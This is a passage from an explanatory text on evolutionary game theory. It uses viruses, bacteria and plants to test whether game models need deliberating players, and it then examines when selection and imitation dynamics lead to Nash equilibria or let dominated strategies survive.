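The Hawk-Dove calculation has no step in which an animal deliberates. But real fighting animals have brains, so deliberation might produce some of the behavior that the model explains by inheritance. Viruses, bacteria and plants allow a more direct test of claim (a), that the models need organisms that deliberate, because they have no nervous system. If the claim is true, the models should fail for them.

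### A virus in a Prisoner's Dilemma

The biologists Paul Turner and Lin Chao came across a Prisoner's Dilemma in a virus while studying whether viruses adapt faster when they can exchange parts of their genomes (reviewed in Singhal, Balitactac and colleagues, 2024, *Experimental Evolution Studies in Φ6 Cystovirus*). Their virus, Φ6, infects bacteria, and different strains can swap pieces of genome when they infect the same cell. They grew three lines of it for 250 generations with five viruses to each bacterium, so that most cells took in several viruses. They grew three other lines with one virus to every 500 bacteria, so that nearly every virus had a cell to itself.

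The lines from crowded cells became better at reproducing in crowded cells but did poorly on their own. Turner and Chao explained this by competition inside the cell. A virus makes its host produce the proteins it needs, and when several viruses infect one cell, any of them can use those proteins. A virus that adds a lot to this shared supply is in effect a cooperator, while one that adds less but takes a larger share is a defector.

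Because laboratories can freeze a virus and revive it later, Turner and Chao could make one of the evolved viruses compete with its own ancestor. The table gives the fitness of the type on the left, with the fitness of an ancestor that shares cells only with other ancestors set to 1.

| | Shares a cell with the ancestor | Shares a cell with the evolved type |
|---|---|---|
| **Ancestor (cooperates)** | 1 | 0.65 |
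| **Evolved type (defects)** | 1.99 | 0.83 |

To get these numbers, they mixed the two types in five proportions, with the evolved type making up 10 to 90 per cent. Its fitness relative to the ancestor fell steadily as it became more common. Extending the fitted line to zero gives 1.99, the fitness of a rare defector that nearly always shares its cell with ancestors. Extending it to 100 per cent gives 1.28, the ratio of the two fitnesses in the right-hand column. In a separate experiment, they let each type infect its own batch of bacteria before mixing the batches, so the evolved type shared cells only with its own kind. Its fitness was then 0.83, and dividing that by 1.28 gives 0.65, the other fitness in the column.

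Defecting is better in both columns, so cooperation is strictly dominated. Defectors therefore spread until they replace the ancestor, and each then has a fitness of 0.83 instead of 1. The four payoffs have the same ranking as those in the Prisoner's Dilemma between two people (3, 2, 0 and −1).

The measurements have weaknesses. Two of the payoffs depend on extending a line beyond the data, and the table represents a contest between two viruses, although the cells held about five. Nobody has confirmed how the evolved virus gains its advantage. Singhal and colleagues think it may get its own genome packed into new virus particles before its rivals' genomes. Turner and Chao could identify the game without knowing this, because the payoffs come from counting descendants.

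The game also changed as the viruses evolved. In a follow-up, *Escape from Prisoner's Dilemma in RNA phage Phi6*, the experimenters kept the ancestor in conditions where each cell held only one virus and its copies, so that cooperation could evolve. When the resulting cooperators competed with the defectors, the payoffs matched those of the Hawk-Dove game. A cooperator among defectors did better than a defector among defectors, so the two types should coexist. Turner and Chao had pointed out an extreme case of this. Some viruses lose the genes for their proteins and can reproduce only by using the proteins of complete viruses. Such a virus can never take over completely, because a population of its own kind has a fitness of zero.

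### Bacteria that play rock-paper-scissors

In 2002 Benjamin Kerr, Margaret Riley, Marcus Feldman and Brendan Bohannan reported a version of rock-paper-scissors among three strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Children playing the game try to guess each other's next move, but each bacterium inherits one strategy and keeps it for life. One strain makes a toxin called colicin and is immune to it, a second is sensitive to the toxin, and a third is resistant.

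Stanford University's *'Rock-paper-scissors' preserves biodiversity in bacterial neighborhoods* explains why each strain beats one of the others. Producers kill sensitive cells with a toxin that enters through a surface molecule that also lets in nutrients. In resistant cells, a mutation has altered this molecule, which keeps the toxin out but lets in less food, so sensitive cells outgrow resistant ones. Resistant cells in turn outgrow producers, because carrying the toxin genes slows the producers' growth. When Kerr and his colleagues grew pairs of strains on plates, the resistant strain grew at 0.73 times the rate of the sensitive strain and 1.9 times the rate of the producers.

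They then grew all three strains together in three environments. The first was a shaken flask, where any cell could meet any other. The second was the surface of a plate. Every day the researchers pressed the plate onto velvet and then pressed a fresh plate onto the same velvet, which copied the pattern of colonies. The third was like the second, except that they turned the old plate and pressed it down several times, which scrambled the pattern.

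On the undisturbed plates, all three strains were still abundant after a week, or about 66 generations. Photographs showed patches of the producing strain advancing into sensitive patches while resistant patches advanced into the producers. In the flask and on the scrambled plates, the producers killed the sensitive cells and the resistant cells then outgrew the producers, until only the resistant strain was detectable.

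The strains and their inherited behaviour were the same in all three environments, and only the pattern of meetings differed. The Hawk-Dove calculation also makes an assumption about this pattern, that animals meet at random. The researchers stopped after a week because new resistant mutants had arisen among the sensitive cells, so the experiment doesn't show that the three strains would coexist indefinitely. In their computer simulation, where no mutants arise, the three strains coexisted for at least 10,000 turnovers of the population under a wide range of conditions.

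### How tall should a tree be?

Microbes reproduce fast enough for biologists to watch selection happen in a laboratory, but for trees they have to reason from the costs and benefits of a trait. Morris, Lundberg and Brown (2016) begin *On strategies of plant behaviour* by asking how tall a tree should be. If a tree's neighbours have height u and it needs a small extra height θ to get out of their shade, its best height is v* = u + θ. If every tree in a population follows this rule, the best height keeps rising until the extra wood and the difficulty of moving water up a longer stem outweigh the benefit of the extra light.

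A small example shows where the race for height can end. Suppose that two neighbouring trees receive enough light between them to produce 14 seedlings. Trees of equal height get enough light for 7 each, and a taller tree gets enough for all 14. Trees can grow to height 0, 1, 2 or 3, and making the wood for heights 1, 2 and 3 reduces a tree's output by 1, 3 and 7 seedlings respectively. The third column gives the success of a rare tree that is one step taller than the rest.

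| Height of the stand | Seedlings per tree | Taller tree, all light shared | Taller tree, half the light private |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 13 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 11 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 0 | | |

When all the light is shared, a taller type can invade at every step, until the trees reach height 3 and have nothing left for seedlings. *Competitive games among plants*, from the University of Texas at Austin, describes a model with this result, published by Farrior in 2014, and a remedy. In Farrior's model, part of the light is private to each tree, so a taller neighbour cannot take all of it. The last column assumes that half is private. A tree of height 3 among trees of height 2 then leaves 3.5 seedlings to their 4, and shorter trees also leave fewer than 4. The stand therefore stays at height 2, although each tree would leave 7 seedlings if they all stayed low.

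Falster and Westoby (2003), in *Plant height and evolutionary games*, explain the vertical structure of the world's vegetation in this way, as the result of arms races that are inefficient for plant growth. Some of the best practical evidence comes from farming. Montazeaud, Roumet and colleagues (2025), in *Mixing varieties mitigates early root competition in wheat*, note that breeders greatly increased cereal yields by introducing dwarfing genes, which made the plants shorter and so reduced competition for light between neighbours. A farmer can sow a whole field with short wheat, but in a wild population taller mutants would grow above the short plants and leave more seed.

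Each tree in the example grows to the height its genes specify, without measuring its neighbours or aiming at any height. Taller types leave more seedlings until the resources needed for more wood outweigh the benefit of extra height.

### Roots in shared soil

Plants that share soil face a similar game below ground. Suppose the soil around two plants holds enough nutrients for 100 seeds, and the plants take up all of them in proportion to their roots. Each gram of root uses nutrients that could have made one seed. If both plants grow 5 grams of root, each makes 50 − 5 = 45 seeds. If one grows 10 grams while its neighbour grows 5, it gets two thirds of the nutrients and makes about 57 seeds, while the neighbour makes 28. Larger root systems therefore spread until both plants grow 25 grams, where a plant that grew more or less would make fewer seeds than if it matched its neighbour. Each plant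 then makes only 25 seeds, and all the root beyond the first few grams serves to take nutrients that the neighbour would otherwise have had.

Morris and colleagues extended a general model of this game. Let N plants share the soil, let r be the total amount of root, H(r) the nutrients that this amount collects, and c the cost of a unit of root. At the evolutionarily stable strategy,

(1/N) H′(r) + ((N − 1)/N) H(r)/r = c.

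H′(r) is what one more unit of root adds to the total harvest. H(r)/r is the average harvest per unit of root, which is larger because the first roots collect the easiest nutrients. A plant alone (N = 1) grows roots until the last unit adds only as much as it takes to grow. That amount of root is also best for a group. With more plants, the average harvest counts for more, because a new root takes part of its harvest from the neighbours' shares. In the example H is always 100, so H′(r) is 0 and the equation gives ½ × 100/r = 1. The plants therefore grow 50 grams of root in total, or 25 each.

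The same model can describe competition for light, where a slightly larger plant often gets much more than a proportional share. If shares depend on each plant's investment raised to the power 1.5, the second term of the equation grows by half, and each plant in the example uses 37.5 of its 50 seeds' worth of nutrients to compete. Morris and colleagues describe plants as "non-cognitively deciding" how much root to grow.

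Biologists call this outcome a tragedy of the commons, after Garrett Hardin's story of herders who overgraze a shared pasture. Gersani, Brown and colleagues (2001), in *Tragedy of the commons as a result of root competition*, tested the prediction with soybeans in a glasshouse. Some plants had their own soil, while others grew in pairs that shared twice as much soil and nutrients, so the amount per plant was the same. The sharing plants grew 85 per cent more root. The plants with their own soil made 30 per cent more seed by weight, because they had more pods (8.70 against 7.66), more seeds in each pod and slightly heavier seeds.

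### The dispute over the soybean experiment

Critics objected that a sharing plant could reach twice as much soil as a plant on its own, so its roots might grow more because they have more room rather than because of competition. Semchenko, Hutchings and John (2007), in *Challenging the tragedy of the commons in root competition*, suggested that plants in partitioned pots inhibit their own root growth through substances their roots release, and that plants in large shared pots place their roots inefficiently.

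Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *No neighbour-induced increase in root growth of soybean and sunflower*, tried to remove the problem by keeping both the volume of soil and the concentration of nutrients the same for every plant. They used 24 pots for each species and put two plants in each pot, with 4.5 litres of soil each. In half the pots, a plastic film separated the plants completely. In the other half, a nylon mesh with 48-micrometre holes stopped roots but let water and dissolved nutrients through.

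The soybeans behind the mesh grew no more root than those behind the film, and their seeds did not differ either. The sunflowers behind the mesh grew less above ground and had slightly smaller roots, though the difference in roots was just short of statistical significance. Neither species did what the root game predicts. Chen and colleagues note that experiments on other species have also given mixed results. Oats, wild pansy and field mustard grew roots according to the nutrients available, whether or not they had neighbours. Peas and common beans overproduced roots in some studies but not in others.

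They also explain why their own experiment might have missed the effect. Nutrients move slowly through soil, so plants on either side of a mesh may share only some of them, whereas the model assumes that a nutrient taken up anywhere is immediately missing everywhere. Varieties may also differ, and breeders may have changed how soybean roots respond.

Cabal (2022), in *Root tragedy of the commons*, defends the original experiment but thinks researchers have mistaken the effect for an aggressive response to a detected rival. In the model, a plant responds only to the nutrients its roots take up. If a neighbour uses up nutrients, the plant's best amount of root changes, and the plant adjusts without any information about why the nutrients disappeared. Using his own version of the 2001 model, Cabal calculates that a plant sharing soil with one other should grow 15 per cent more root than a plant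 with its own soil, and a plant sharing with nine others 30 per cent more. The sharing plants collect more nutrients, but not enough to make up for growing the extra root.

On this reading, an experiment with a mesh cannot test the model. Two identical plants deplete the soil equally on both sides, so no difference in concentration drives nutrients through the mesh, and each plant has the same nutrients available as it would behind a film. Other substances that roots release can still pass through. Cabal concludes that Chen's experiment tested whether soybeans detect a rival and found that they don't, while the 2001 experiment showed that they overproduce roots when they share nutrients. He suggests growing plants alone and varying how fast the soil loses nutrients, which would imitate the effect of a neighbour's roots.

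Cabal reconciles the two soybean results but does not fully answer the objection about space. He takes the root density of a plant with its own soil as the best density for any number of plants, which is right only if the amount of room has no effect of its own. His argument against the mesh is also strongest if the two plants stay identical, because a plant that happened to grow more roots would start to draw nutrients from the other side, though slowly.

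The dispute leaves it uncertain whether soybeans play this game and how common the game is among plants. If soybeans do not overproduce roots, the model has the wrong payoffs for them, perhaps because real soil is only partly shared or because breeding has changed the plants. Neither side suggests that a soybean would have to understand its situation for the prediction to hold. In Cabal's account, the plants that overproduce are the ones with the least information. To grow the amount of root that is best for all, plants would have to detect their neighbours and measure how much those neighbours' roots were gaining.

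### Plants that adjust to their neighbours

The plants discussed so far could have been following fixed programs. But many plants change how they grow in response to their surroundings, and some biologists call this choosing.

*Potentilla reptans*, or creeping cinquefoil, is a low plant that spreads by runners. In *Decision-making in plants under competition*, Gruntman, Groß and colleagues (2017) grew cinquefoils among strips of transparent green plastic that filtered light as leaves do. The strips imitated neighbours that were short or tall, and dense or sparse. The researchers expected the plants to grow upwards among short, dense neighbours, which they could overtop. Among tall, dense neighbours, they expected thinner, broader leaves, which catch more light in shade. Among tall, sparse neighbours, they expected longer runners, which could carry new shoots out of the shade.

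The first two predictions held. Plants were tallest for their width among short, dense strips and had the most leaf area per gram among tall, dense ones. The evidence for the third was weaker. The total length of runners increased among tall neighbours, but the effect was barely significant and did not appear in a second analysis that allowed for plant size. The treatments accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation in the plants' growth, while size and genetic differences between plants accounted for 48 per cent.

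The researchers traced the responses to the light. Leaves absorb red light but let through much of the far-red light just beyond it in the spectrum, so a low proportion of red light indicates neighbours. Under short, dense strips, the proportion of red light increased with height, and the plants grew upwards. Under tall, dense strips, the light was uniformly dim. Gruntman and colleagues conclude that the plants used the best of several responses in each setting. They showed that the responses differ in the expected direction, but to show that each was the best, they would also have to force some plants into the wrong response and find that they left fewer offspring.

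Plants can also respond to how much their nutrient supply varies. Lee, Segundo-Ortin and Calvo (2023), in *Decision Making in Plants*, describe an experiment on peas that Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh published in 2016. The experimenters divided each plant's roots between two pots that received the same nutrients on average, one with a constant supply and the other with a fluctuating one. The plants grew more root in the fluctuating pot when the average was low, and more in the constant pot when it was high enough for their needs.

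This pattern fits risk sensitivity theory, which biologists had developed to explain how animals look for food. Suppose that a plant needs 5 units to set seed. If the average is 3, a constant supply is never enough, while a supply that is 0 half the time and 6 the other half is enough half the time. If the average is 7, a constant supply is always enough, while a supply that alternates between 2 and 12 fails half the time. Plants that favour the variable pot when nutrients are poor and the constant pot when they are rich would therefore leave more descendants than plants that always favour the same pot. A person who understood the odds would make the same choice, but the roots need only a growth response that depends on the average and the variation.

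### Do plants make decisions?

Lee and colleagues think that such responses are decisions. They say an organism makes a decision if it selects between courses of action by evaluating them with information it has collected, not at random. *Escherichia coli* swims towards some substances and away from others by comparing concentrations at successive moments, and many researchers already call this a simple form of decision-making. Plants also combine several kinds of information. For example, the roots of velvetleaf (*Abutilon theophrasti*) spread widely when the plant grows alone. They avoid a competitor's roots if nutrients are evenly distributed, but do so less if nutrients are patchy. Lee and colleagues conclude that anyone who accepts that bacteria make decisions should accept that plants do too.

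They also argue that a decision doesn't need a central controller, since a leech chooses between swimming and crawling through the joint activity of 21 separate clusters of nerve cells. They reject the view that only conscious deliberation counts, because it would exclude the unconscious human decisions that cognitive scientists accept. They answer the objection that plants do not move by saying that plants do move, mostly by growing, and that behaviour need not involve movement.

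Khattar, Calvo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding interdisciplinary perspectives of plant intelligence*, summarise sceptics' other reasons for not calling plants intelligent. Sceptics argue that plants have no nerves and make no conscious decisions, and that the label is unnecessary. The last point is fair for *Potentilla reptans*, since one can describe how light changes its growth without adding that it decided anything. The sceptics also doubt that a plant is always an individual in the way an animal is. Advocates reply that the usual theories of intelligence were based on animals with brains, and so excluded plants from the start.

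Khattar and colleagues also surveyed 150 people who worked or studied in fields related to plants. Respondents' opinions on plant intelligence were associated with their personal beliefs, such as how far they accepted traditional forms of knowledge, but not with their field or their familiarity with the evidence. This suggests that the disagreement is not mainly about experimental results. However, only about one in ten of those e-mailed took part, so the result may not hold for plant scientists in general.

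One of the sceptics' points does matter to game theory. A cinquefoil's runners produce new shoots genetically identical to the old ones, so a biologist calculating payoffs has to know whether the player is a single shoot or the whole clone. If it is the clone, a shoot that shades its sister gains nothing for the player. The answer depends on heredity, however, and biologists would need it even if everyone agreed that plants have no minds.

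The rest of the argument doesn't affect the models. Suppose that half the sites where cinquefoils grow have short neighbours and half have tall ones. Growing upwards yields 10 seeds among short neighbours and 2 among tall ones, while growing thin leaves yields 6 and 5. Plants that always grow upwards average 6 seeds, and plants that always grow thin leaves average 5.5. A type that grows upwards among short neighbours and thin leaves among tall ones averages 7.5. If the light receptors it needs reduce its output by half a seed, it still averages 7 and spreads.

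Lee and colleagues could call this type's behaviour a decision, because the plant uses information about its neighbours to select a response. A sceptic could call it a growth response to light. Both would calculate the same payoffs, 7 seeds against 6 and 5.5, and predict that the type spreads. Lee and colleagues argue that an organism can decide without deliberating, and they do not claim that plants deliberate. If they are right, plants make decisions but still lack PP-rationality, the kind that requires reasoning from reasons.

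## Does selection end where rational players would end?

The Hawk-Dove population settled at half Hawks, the trees stopped at height 2, and the viruses in crowded cells all became defectors. Each of these outcomes is a Nash equilibrium, so rational players with the same payoffs could have reached it too. Claim (b) is that selection always ends at such an outcome. Mathematicians have proved parts of this claim, but only under certain conditions.

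### Stable strategies and Nash equilibria

Part of the answer follows from the definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). If I is an ESS, any alternative J either gets less than I does against I, or gets the same against I but does worse than I against J. J therefore never gets more than I against I, so two players who both use I are at a Nash equilibrium. Maynard Smith and Price did not see this connection at first, the economist Reinhard Selten recalled at a Nobel seminar published as *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994).

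Not every Nash equilibrium is an ESS. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a game in which two players get 2 each if both choose S₁, and 1 each otherwise. If both choose S₂, neither gains by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But in a population where everyone else has S₂, S₁ mutants do as well as the rest against S₂ and better against each other, so S₂ is not an ESS. The mutants' advantage is tiny while they are rare. Under the replicator dynamics, a mutant share of 0.1 per cent takes about a thousand units of time to reach one half, but after that S₁ takes over quickly.

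### Where the replicator dynamics comes to rest

A population of Doves stays a population of Doves until a Hawk appears, because a strategy with a share of zero has nobody to reproduce it. The population is at rest, but it is not at a Nash equilibrium, since an animal that played Hawk would get 2 instead of 1. Any theorem that links resting points to Nash equilibria has to exclude such cases. At the same seminar, the economist Jörgen Weibull stated three results that do so:

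- If every strategy is present and the shares do not change, the population is at a Nash equilibrium.
- If the population stays close to a state after any small disturbance, including the arrival of a few individuals with a missing strategy, that state is a Nash equilibrium.
- If every strategy is present at the start and the shares approach a fixed limit, that limit is a Nash equilibrium.

The first result holds because a strategy's share stays constant only if the strategy earns exactly the average. If all the strategies are present and all earn the average, nobody could gain by changing strategy. For the third, suppose that the shares approached a limit at which some strategy would earn 0.5 more than the average. Close to the limit, it would still earn at least 0.4 more, so its share would grow by at least 40 per cent per unit of time for ever, but a share cannot exceed 1. The second result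 holds because, if a few mutants arrived in a population at a state that was not a Nash equilibrium, the same growth would carry the population away from that state.

Conversely, every Nash equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy is a resting point, because the pure strategies it uses all earn the same payoff. Some of these resting points are unstable, like the population of S₂.

Weibull's results concern strategies that offspring copy exactly. Selten and the biologist Peter Hammerstein extended the connection to a standard model in which two genes influence behaviour and sexual reproduction reshuffles them. They compared the population to a streetcar. It may wait at a temporary stop, where the genes already present can take it no further, until a new mutation gets it moving again. At the terminal stop, no mutation can change how common each behaviour is, and they proved that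 a population there must be at a Nash equilibrium. The population stuck at 50 per cent Hawks, because only animals with two different gene versions were Hawks, was at a temporary stop. Their theorem does not guarantee that a population ever reaches the terminal stop.

### Nash's two readings of his equilibrium

In his 1950 thesis, Nash gave two reasons to expect an equilibrium. One concerns rational players who know the whole game and play it once. Nash argued, as Riechert and Hammerstein later did, that such players would depart from any prediction that was not an equilibrium. The argument requires a unique prediction, and there isn't one for the two friends choosing between cafés. Nash called this reading "quite strongly a rationalistic and idealizing interpretation".

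In Nash's "mass action" reading, members of large populations learn from experience instead. He supposed that each game is played by one participant drawn at random from each population, and that each pure strategy has a stable average frequency in its population. Participants who know how well each strategy does against these frequencies will use only the best ones, so the frequencies form a Nash equilibrium.

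Nash assumed here that the frequencies are stable and that participants end up using only the best strategies, both of which a biologist would want to derive. In Weibull's results, differences in reproduction replace the participants' learning, and only the third result requires the frequencies to settle. Selten said that the mass-action reading had guided biologists from the beginning, although they could not have taken it from Nash, because his thesis was unpublished.

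A population's history can also determine which equilibrium it reaches when reasoning from the payoffs alone cannot. Suppose that many people choose between the two cafés, 60 per cent of them go to café A, and each person is trying to meet one other, chosen at random. Going to A then succeeds 60 per cent of the time and going to B 40 per cent. If the more successful habit spreads, everyone ends up at A. Had 60 per cent started at B, everyone would have ended up at B.

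The match between a mixed strategy and a population of fixed types is less exact when the population is small. The café game also has an equilibrium in which each friend tosses a coin. But suppose that ten people split evenly between the cafés. Each has four possible partners at their own café and would have five at the other, so each would do better by switching. In any other split, someone would also gain by switching, unless all ten go to the same café. Five Hawks and five Doves, by contrast, have no reason to change. *Finite-Population "Mass-Action" and Evolutionary Stability* (2011) gives the general rule for games with two players and two strategies each. A mixed equilibrium corresponds to a small population of fixed types in which no one gains by switching exactly when the equilibrium is neutrally stable, which means that no rare mutant does better than the common type, though some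 may do equally well.

### Why selection removes a strictly dominated strategy

A rational player never uses a strictly dominated strategy, and the replicator dynamics removes such strategies too. The mathematician Ethan Akin proved this in 1980, and the proof takes two lines. Let C be a strategy that D strictly dominates, let F be the payoff of each, and let δ be the smallest amount by which D's payoff exceeds C's in any state of the population. Each share grows at the rate of its payoff minus the average F̄, so

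d/dt ln(x_C/x_D) = (F_C − F̄) − (F_D − F̄) = F_C − F_D ≤ −δ,

and therefore x_C/x_D is at most e^(−δt) times its value at the start.

The population's average payoff cancels when the growth rates of two strategies are compared, so a strategy that always does worse than another dies out whatever the rest of the population does, even if the population never settles. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 0 and −1, defecting always gives a payoff exactly 1 higher than cooperating. If a population starts with 99 cooperators for every defector, cooperators make up 40 per cent after five units of time and less than half a per cent after ten. The proof requires some defectors at the start, since without them the population goes on cooperating.

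The result also requires the dominated strategy to be strictly worse in every state. A weakly dominated strategy does worse than another against some opponents and equally well against the rest, and it can survive. Consider three types with these payoffs:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **B** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | −1 |

A weakly dominates B because it does better against C and equally well against A and B. C does worse than both in every contest, so it dies out, and A's advantage over B disappears with it. If the three types start with equal shares, the population ends with 59 per cent A and 41 per cent B. A rational player who thought there was any chance of meeting a C would choose A. The final mixture is still a Nash equilibrium, as Weibull's third result implies.

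Mixed strategies can also dominate, and then the timing of reproduction matters. Viossat (2018), in *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies*, explains a result that Dekel and Scotchmer published in 1992 about species with separate generations. In a small example of the effect, the conditions alternate between two kinds from one generation to the next. The payoffs are numbers of offspring:

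| | Even generations | Odd generations |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4 | 1 |
| **B** | 1 | 4 |
| **C** | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Tossing a coin between A and B gives 2.5 on average in every generation, so this mixed strategy strictly dominates C, which gives 2.4. But over two generations an A or B lineage multiplies by 4 × 1 = 4, while a C lineage multiplies by 2.4 × 2.4 = 5.76, so C takes over. If some individuals inherited the mixed strategy, their lineage would multiply by 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 and displace C. A rational player can always decide to randomise, but selection can favour randomising only if a type that does it exists.

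If individuals reproduce continuously, growth rates add up instead of multiplying, and A and B beat C on average. But the same problem arises when the payoffs are amounts of food and each extra unit adds less to an animal's growth rate than the one before. Hofbauer and Weibull (1996), in *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*, proved that selection removes every strictly dominated strategy as long as payoffs translate into growth without diminishing returns. They also showed that when returns diminish, strictly dominated strategies survive in some games. Measuring payoffs in growth rates avoids this problem.

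### Populations that never settle

Weibull's third result applies only if the shares approach a limit, and in some games they never do. In rock-paper-scissors, paper spreads when rock is common, then scissors spreads, and then rock again. The Stanford Encyclopedia shows that the ordinary game has no ESS. Its only Nash equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, but a mutant that always plays rock does as well as this strategy, whether the opponent plays the equilibrium strategy or always plays rock, so the equilibrium strategy fails the tie-break.

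What the population does depends on how much a loss costs. Let a win pay a, a loss cost b and a draw pay nothing. From the replicator equation,

d/dt ln(x₁x₂x₃) = (a − b)(1 − 3(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁)).

The second bracket is zero when the three shares are equal and positive otherwise. If a win adds more to a player's payoff than a loss subtracts, the product of the shares rises until they are equal, and the population settles at the Nash equilibrium. If the two amounts are equal, the product stays constant, and the population repeats the same loop forever. If a loss subtracts more, the product shrinks, and the swings widen until each strategy in turn makes up almost the whole population. The Nash equilibrium is one third of each strategy in all three games.

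In the game where the amounts are equal, the cycling population matches the equilibrium on average. Each share returns to its starting value after a full round, so over that round each strategy must earn the same on average as the population. The population's average payoff is always zero, because every win is someone else's equal loss. Each strategy therefore averages zero over the round, which is possible only if the three shares average a third each. Added up over many generations, the moves would occur in the same proportions as among rational players, although the shares might never have been equal at any moment.

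The online essay *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* gives the side-blotched lizard as an example of a species in which the proportions of three types of male cycle. Orange males dominate blue males, blue males cooperate and so outcompete yellow males, and yellow males sneak matings from orange males. The essay also quotes Maynard Smith, who called the emphasis on equilibrium an obvious weakness of the game-theoretic approach to evolution, since evolution is a process of change.

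In a real population, wide swings can end the cycle because a very rare type may die out. If rock dies out, scissors beats paper and takes over, although any new rock would beat it. The bacteria in the shaken flask ended this way, with only the resistant strain left. That population was not at a Nash equilibrium, because any sensitive cells would have outgrown the resistant ones, but it had stopped changing because selection cannot bring back a type that has died out.

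### The feeble twin

So far, each individual has kept one strategy for life, and only births and deaths have changed each strategy's share of the population. Economists also study populations whose members switch strategies by simple rules. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, showed that these populations often eliminate dominated strategies less reliably than populations that inherit their strategies, even though their members can compare payoffs.

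They compare several switching rules. Under each, individuals occasionally consider one alternative strategy and either switch to it or keep their own.

| Rule | Which alternative an individual considers | Chance of switching |
|---|---|---|
| **Pairwise imitation** | The strategy of someone it meets at random | Proportional to how much more the alternative pays than its own strategy |
| **Smith** | Any possible strategy, all equally likely | The same as for pairwise imitation |
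| **Brown-von Neumann-Nash (BNN)** | Any possible strategy, all equally likely | Proportional to how much more the alternative pays than the population average |

Pairwise imitation leads to the replicator dynamics, so Akin's proof covers it. The other two rules lead to different equations. If [z]₊ stands for z when z is positive and for 0 otherwise, they are

Smith: dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ xⱼ[Fᵢ − Fⱼ]₊ − xᵢ Σⱼ [Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊

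BNN: dxᵢ/dt = [Fᵢ − F̄]₊ − xᵢ Σⱼ [Fⱼ − F̄]₊.

In both cases, the first term counts the individuals who take up strategy i, and the second counts those who give it up. Neither first term has xᵢ as a factor, so individuals can adopt a strategy that nobody is using, which they cannot do under imitation.

Hofbauer and Sandholm start with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a loss lowers a player's payoff more than a win raises it, so the population keeps cycling. They then add a fourth strategy that is an exact copy of scissors. Under the Smith and BNN rules, the shares of scissors and its twin become equal over time because the two always get the same payoff. They then lower the twin's payoff by a small amount d in every contest, so that scissors strictly dominates this "feeble twin". But a small change in payoffs changes the cycle only slightly, so the twin's share stays well above zero.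 For a small enough d, its share repeatedly rises above one sixth from nearly any starting point.

To see why, suppose that the payoff is 1 for a win and −2 for a loss, that d is 0.1, and that at one point in the cycle the population is 10 per cent rock, 70 per cent paper, 18 per cent scissors and 2 per cent twin. Scissors does well because paper is common.

| | Share | Payoff | Gain in share per unit of time, Smith rule | Gain in share per unit of time, imitation |
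|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scissors** | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.732 | 0.132 |
| **Feeble twin** | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.648 | 0.013 |

Under the Smith rule, a paper player is as likely to consider the twin as scissors, and either would be a large improvement on paper, whose payoff is currently −0.3. The twin therefore gains nearly as many users as scissors, although scissors has nine times as many to begin with. Under imitation, a paper player rarely meets anyone who plays the twin. The twin then grows more slowly than scissors, at 63 per cent per unit of time against 73 per cent.

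When rock becomes common, scissors and the twin lose players at about the same percentage rate under either rule. Under the Smith rule, paper and rock players make up the twin's losses by switching to it each time scissors becomes profitable again. Few twin players switch to scissors, because it pays only 0.1 more.

The twin can survive even when it is clearly worse. In computer calculations for this game, its share under the Smith rule keeps returning to 10 per cent or more when d is as large as 0.31, and to 5 per cent when d is 0.47, almost half the payoff from a win. The twin does less well under the BNN rule, where it reaches 10 per cent only if d is 0.14 or less. Under that rule, paper players compare an alternative with the population average, and the twin's advantage over the average is smaller than its advantage over paper.

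Hofbauer and Sandholm also proved a more general theorem. It covers any rule under which switching responds smoothly to payoffs, strategies with higher payoffs tend to grow, the population rests only at Nash equilibria, and individuals sometimes take up an unused strategy that would have the highest payoff. For every such rule, there is a game in which a strictly dominated strategy survives from most starting points. Their simulations show that the twin can survive even if individuals mostly imitate and the Smith rule has only a tenth of the weight. Dominated strategies do die out if individuals always switch to the best strategy, but this requires individuals to notice arbitrarily small differences in payoff.

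Hofbauer and Sandholm agree that anyone who noticed that the twin is always worse than scissors would stop using it. But they argue that noticing this requires comparing the two strategies in every state of the population, which people in large, complicated games may not be able to do. The twin's survival also depends on the population never settling. If the shares approached a limit under these rules, the limit would be a Nash equilibrium, and nobody would be using the twin.

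### Imitation that favours rare or common strategies

Hofbauer and Sandholm's theorem does not cover pure imitation, which had seemed to eliminate dominated strategies. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of Dominated Strategies Under Imitation Dynamics*, showed that it does so only if the probability that an individual considers a strategy equals that strategy's share of the population. This condition holds if each individual meets one other at random, but it may not if each meets several.

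Suppose an individual meets three others, lists the strategies they use, and considers each with equal probability. If 10 per cent of the population uses one of two strategies, the individual considers that strategy 13.6 per cent of the time, so the rule favours rare strategies. If the individual instead considers whichever strategy most of the three use, the chance falls to 2.8 per cent, so the rule favours common ones.

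Such a bias can keep a dominated strategy in use even when there are only two strategies and the population settles. Suppose that strategy A always has a higher payoff than B, and that individuals switch out of dissatisfaction, with B's users 10 per cent more likely than A's to act on what they have seen. If each individual meets one other, B dies out. If each meets three others and lists the strategies they use, the population settles at 40 per cent B, which is not a Nash equilibrium. As B becomes rarer, individuals consider it more often than its share warrants, and at 40 per cent this offsets its lower payoff.

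Mertikopoulos and Viossat also studied rules under which individuals switch only to strategies that have a higher payoff than their own. Under these rules, a population can settle only at a Nash equilibrium, so a dominated strategy can survive only in a cycle, as the feeble twin does. This can happen if individuals are biased towards either rare or common strategies.

They find it ironic that the standard imitation models get their rational-looking results from an equation borrowed from biology. The replicator equation was a model of natural selection before economists reinterpreted it as a model of imitation. In a model of inheritance, it makes sense for a type to grow in proportion to its numbers, because each individual has its own offspring. People who copy each other have no particular reason to behave that way.

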